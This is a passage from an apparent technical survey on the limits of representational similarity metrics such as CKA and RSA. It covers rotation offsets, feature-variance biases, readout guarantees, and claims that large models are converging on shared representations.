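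Turning the preferred directions does not rotate the activations, because the ReLU is applied after the turn. Metrics unaffected by rotation therefore still show a difference. Braun and colleagues and Theiss and colleagues had already changed a network's similarities without changing its function, but they could use redundant units or change the scale of features. Here the only change is where the tiling of the circle begins.

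The effect shrinks as the number of units grows. For units this broadly tuned, when their number n is a multiple of four, the largest change in the cosine similarity of two stimuli is (2/n) tan(π/n). This maximum is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But training can undo the benefit of extra units. In networks with 15 units, noisy training sometimes aligned the units with only four directions, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four units. In both cases, the similarities again varied between networks and within one network as training continued.

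Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. They estimated each network's offset, the equivalent of φ, and compared networks with 15 active units. The similarity between two copies 25° apart correlated with the size of the offset (r = 0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (r = 0.03). CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew (r = −0.91). Low CKA scores in this experiment therefore reflected arbitrary differences in offset rather than differences in how well the networks did their task.

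The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat every direction alike. If a task treats upright images differently from rotated ones, the offset matters and a metric should reflect it. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that the similarity matrices of standard image networks change when the images rotate. But nothing requires those networks to treat all orientations alike, so the changes may affect what the networks can do.

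### Measurements that change when a model does not

Rotating activations does not change CKA or RSA with straight-line distances, but other common measurements are less stable. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotated the residual streams of five small language models and adjusted the neighbouring weights to compensate. The models still produced the same tokens, and the log-probabilities they gave to fixed answers changed by less than 0.0001.

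Karasan tested a method for judging whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method first uses parallel analysis to decide how many principal components of the passage's activations to keep. Parallel analysis shuffles each unit's activations separately to remove the correlations between units, and keeps a component only if its variance is larger than the shuffled data would usually produce. The method then measures how much of the answer's activations lies within the kept components.

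The result of shuffling depends on the axes. The two units that coded camel, otter, seal and trout each had a variance of 3.5, and their principal components had variances of 6.5 and 0.5. Suppose a large set of animals had the same variances. Shuffling would produce components with variances near 3.5, so the component with a variance of 6.5 would pass. After the 45° rotation, the units would have variances of 0.5 and 6.5. Shuffling would then produce a component with a variance of at least 6.5, so the real one would no longer pass. The number of components that pass would drop from one to zero even though the components had not changed.

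Karasan applied five rotations to each model and used three collections of documents, which gave 75 comparisons. The table shows medians, except in the last row.

| Measurement | Effect of rotation |
|---|---|
| Number of components kept, about 39 before rotation | Changed for 79% of passages |
| Decision on whether a passage contains the evidence | Changed for 26% of passages |
| Which of two passages scores higher | Reversed for 10% of questions |
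| Two alternative scores computed from inner products | Changed by less than 0.0000001 |

Most changes in the count were small, with a median of two components, but they altered many decisions. Chance in the shuffling doesn't explain the altered decisions, because repeating the shuffling without a rotation changed none of 1,200. In a further test that only centred the activations and left the variances of the components exactly the same, 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed.

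Karasan argues that a measurement of what a model does should stay the same when only the model's internal axes change. The two alternative scores meet this requirement, and they distinguished the passages about as well as the original score. But like other scores that ignore rotation, they can't show whether individual units match.

### Whether scores can identify a known system

A metric that compares features well should identify the correct answer when that answer is already known. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing brain recordings with recordings from networks of known architecture. They then checked whether linear regression and CKA identified the correct architecture from several candidates. The results varied considerably and depended partly on factors unrelated to the architecture, such as the choice of images.

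*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test that used choices instead of recordings. The researchers fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 image networks' activations to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices. They also matched the variability of each network's choices to that of human choices. Then they treated each network in turn as the true model, simulated choices from it, fitted all 20 networks to those choices, and checked which network predicted them best.

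Random guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. Accuracy rose with the amount of data but levelled off below 80%, even with millions of simulated choices. So the best-fitting network is a reasonable guess at the source of the choices, but that guess is wrong more than one time in five, even when the true source is among the candidates. When the choices come from people, none of the candidates is the true source.

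The errors came mainly from the linear transformation, which changes each network's geometry and can bring a wrong network close to the right one. Peterson and colleagues found that fitted transformations also improve the prediction of human judgments. Fitting that improves these predictions can therefore make it harder to tell which network resembled people before the fitting.

### Features with little variance

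Many of the metrics also have a bias that would remain even with perfect data. They give more weight to features that explain more of a layer's variance, but a feature's variance can be a poor guide to its role in behaviour. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to compute the easy feature, while the hard one required a complicated nonlinear rule. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

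Suppose a layer has one unit for the easy feature, with a variance of 10, and an uncorrelated unit for the hard feature, with a variance of 1. CKA between this layer and a layer with only the easy feature is 10/√(10² + 1²), or 0.995. CKA between it and a layer with only the hard feature is 1/√(10² + 1²), or 0.10. Leaving out the hard feature barely lowers CKA, even though that feature controls half of the network's answers. Mean CCA would be 1 in both comparisons.

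Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern under RSA. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks that had each learned several hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks that computed something different, several easy features of the same inputs.

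Easy features end up with more variance than hard ones partly because networks usually learn them first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other reason is that networks can compute a hard feature in several ways that are not linear recombinations of each other, as with the XOR solutions that used either the sum or the difference of the inputs. The hard feature's variance then spreads over directions that differ between networks. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers, and the biases generally persisted with other optimisers and with weight decay.

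Researchers often judge a model's score against a "noise ceiling", which they estimate by measuring how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. They treat this ceiling as the best score any model could get. If people compute a hard feature in incompatible ways, one person's activity for that feature won't predict another's, and the ceiling won't reflect that activity. A model that lacks the feature entirely could then reach the ceiling. Researchers don't yet know whether brains have biases like those of the trained networks.

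In principle, the gap between a layer's geometry and its function can be far wider. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The stored values reveal almost nothing about what the calculation is about. Nothing suggests that ordinary networks or brains work this way, but the example shows that a system's function need not be visible in the similarities between its representations.

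### What geometry guarantees

Similarities do determine something about function, namely what a linear readout can learn. The neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen defend the study of geometry on these grounds. Suppose a researcher fits a readout to some stimuli with a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights, then applies it to a new stimulus. The prediction is

ŷ = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

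K is the similarity matrix of the first stimuli, k lists their inner products with the new stimulus, y lists the values that the readout should produce, and I is the identity matrix. The activations enter the formula only through inner products, so two layers with the same similarity matrix support the same readouts, which learn equally well from the same examples and make the same errors. On this view, how a layer distributes its information over units makes no difference to a later stage of processing that reads the layer linearly.

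*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) extends the argument to layers that match imperfectly. It assigns each stimulus a random target value and fits a readout to these targets, z, from each of two layers, X and Y. If the fit heavily penalises large weights, the predictions are proportional to XXᵀz and YYᵀz. Their inner product, averaged over all random targets, is then proportional to the inner product of the two similarity matrices, which is the numerator of CKA. With no penalty, the average is the sum of the squared canonical correlations. CKA and CCA therefore both measure how far readouts from the two layers agree across many possible tasks, but they correspond to different penalties on large readout weights.

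This gives the scores a clear meaning, but they reflect an average over arbitrary tasks, and any particular task may be an exception. In the two-unit example, CKA with the easy-only layer was 0.995, even though no readout from that layer could recover the hard feature. The information a readout could extract may also differ from the information the rest of the network or brain actually uses.

Almudévar and Ortega's 2026 work on usable information connects similarity more closely to function by measuring how well one layer can reconstruct another. If a linear map from the first layer rebuilds every activation pattern in the second to within a distance ε, then any readout of the second layer has a counterpart in the first whose output differs by at most ε times the overall size of the original readout's weights. This bound applies to each task separately. But two layers can both support the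 same judgment, such as whether something is edible, even when neither can reconstruct the other.

These guarantees also help explain the pixel experiment. For marked images, the ordinary network and the pixel network have similar geometry, so similar readouts would work on both. The guarantees cover only the stimuli in the matrix, so they don't extend to unmarked images.

### Whether large models converge

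In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used similarity scores to argue that AI models are coming to represent the world in the same way. They reasoned that larger models, trained on more tasks and more data, have fewer ways to succeed and so grow more alike, even when some learn from images and others from text. As evidence, they reported that the stronger a language model was, the more its nearest neighbours for each item overlapped with those in image networks. The highest overlap score was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether that is strong.

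CKA can rise with the size of a model for reasons unrelated to what the model represents. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with n stimuli and p units, CKA is roughly p/(n + p). With 120 stimuli and 4,096 units, it is about 0.97, even though the tables are unrelated. Researchers can correct for this bias, or compare the score with one computed after shuffling the stimuli. Nearest-neighbour agreement does not have this bias, because unrelated layers rarely share neighbours, and how rarely does not depend on their width.

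The other evidence suggests partial convergence. The typical CKA of about 0.2 that Ziyin and Chuang cite is far below what a common geometry would produce, and Mahner and colleagues found that only some dimensions recur widely across image networks. The biases Lampinen and colleagues describe could explain the agreement that does exist. If simple and common features dominate every model's variance, models will look alike even if they compute the harder features differently. Arbitrary offsets like those Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth studied would make models look less alike than they are.

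Even if two models converged on exactly the same geometry, they could still have no matching units. Karasan notes that two layers of the same width have identical similarity matrices exactly when one is a rotation of the other. The models would converge on the same units only if something else caused it, such as an activation function or an optimiser that favours particular axes.

### What each kind of score supports

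| High score | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, CKA or a close Procrustes fit | The systems draw similar distinctions among the tested stimuli | Which properties produce those distinctions, and whether any units match |
| Regression that predicts one layer from another on new stimuli | The first layer's information is linearly available in the second | Whether the second system uses that information, and on which axes |
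| Unit matching that falls when one layer is rotated | The systems share some axes | What the matching units track, and whether people use it |

A score from one row of the table is weak evidence for a claim in another row. For example, the layer with an easy and a hard feature can reconstruct the hard-only layer perfectly, although the CKA between the two layers is 0.10.

None of these scores can identify a shared feature when two properties vary together in the stimuli. Dujmović and colleagues recommend using more varied stimuli and experiments that change one property at a time, as the background swap did. If every large animal in a study were also fierce, researchers would add large, gentle animals and small, fierce ones, so that similarity in size would differ from similarity in fierceness.
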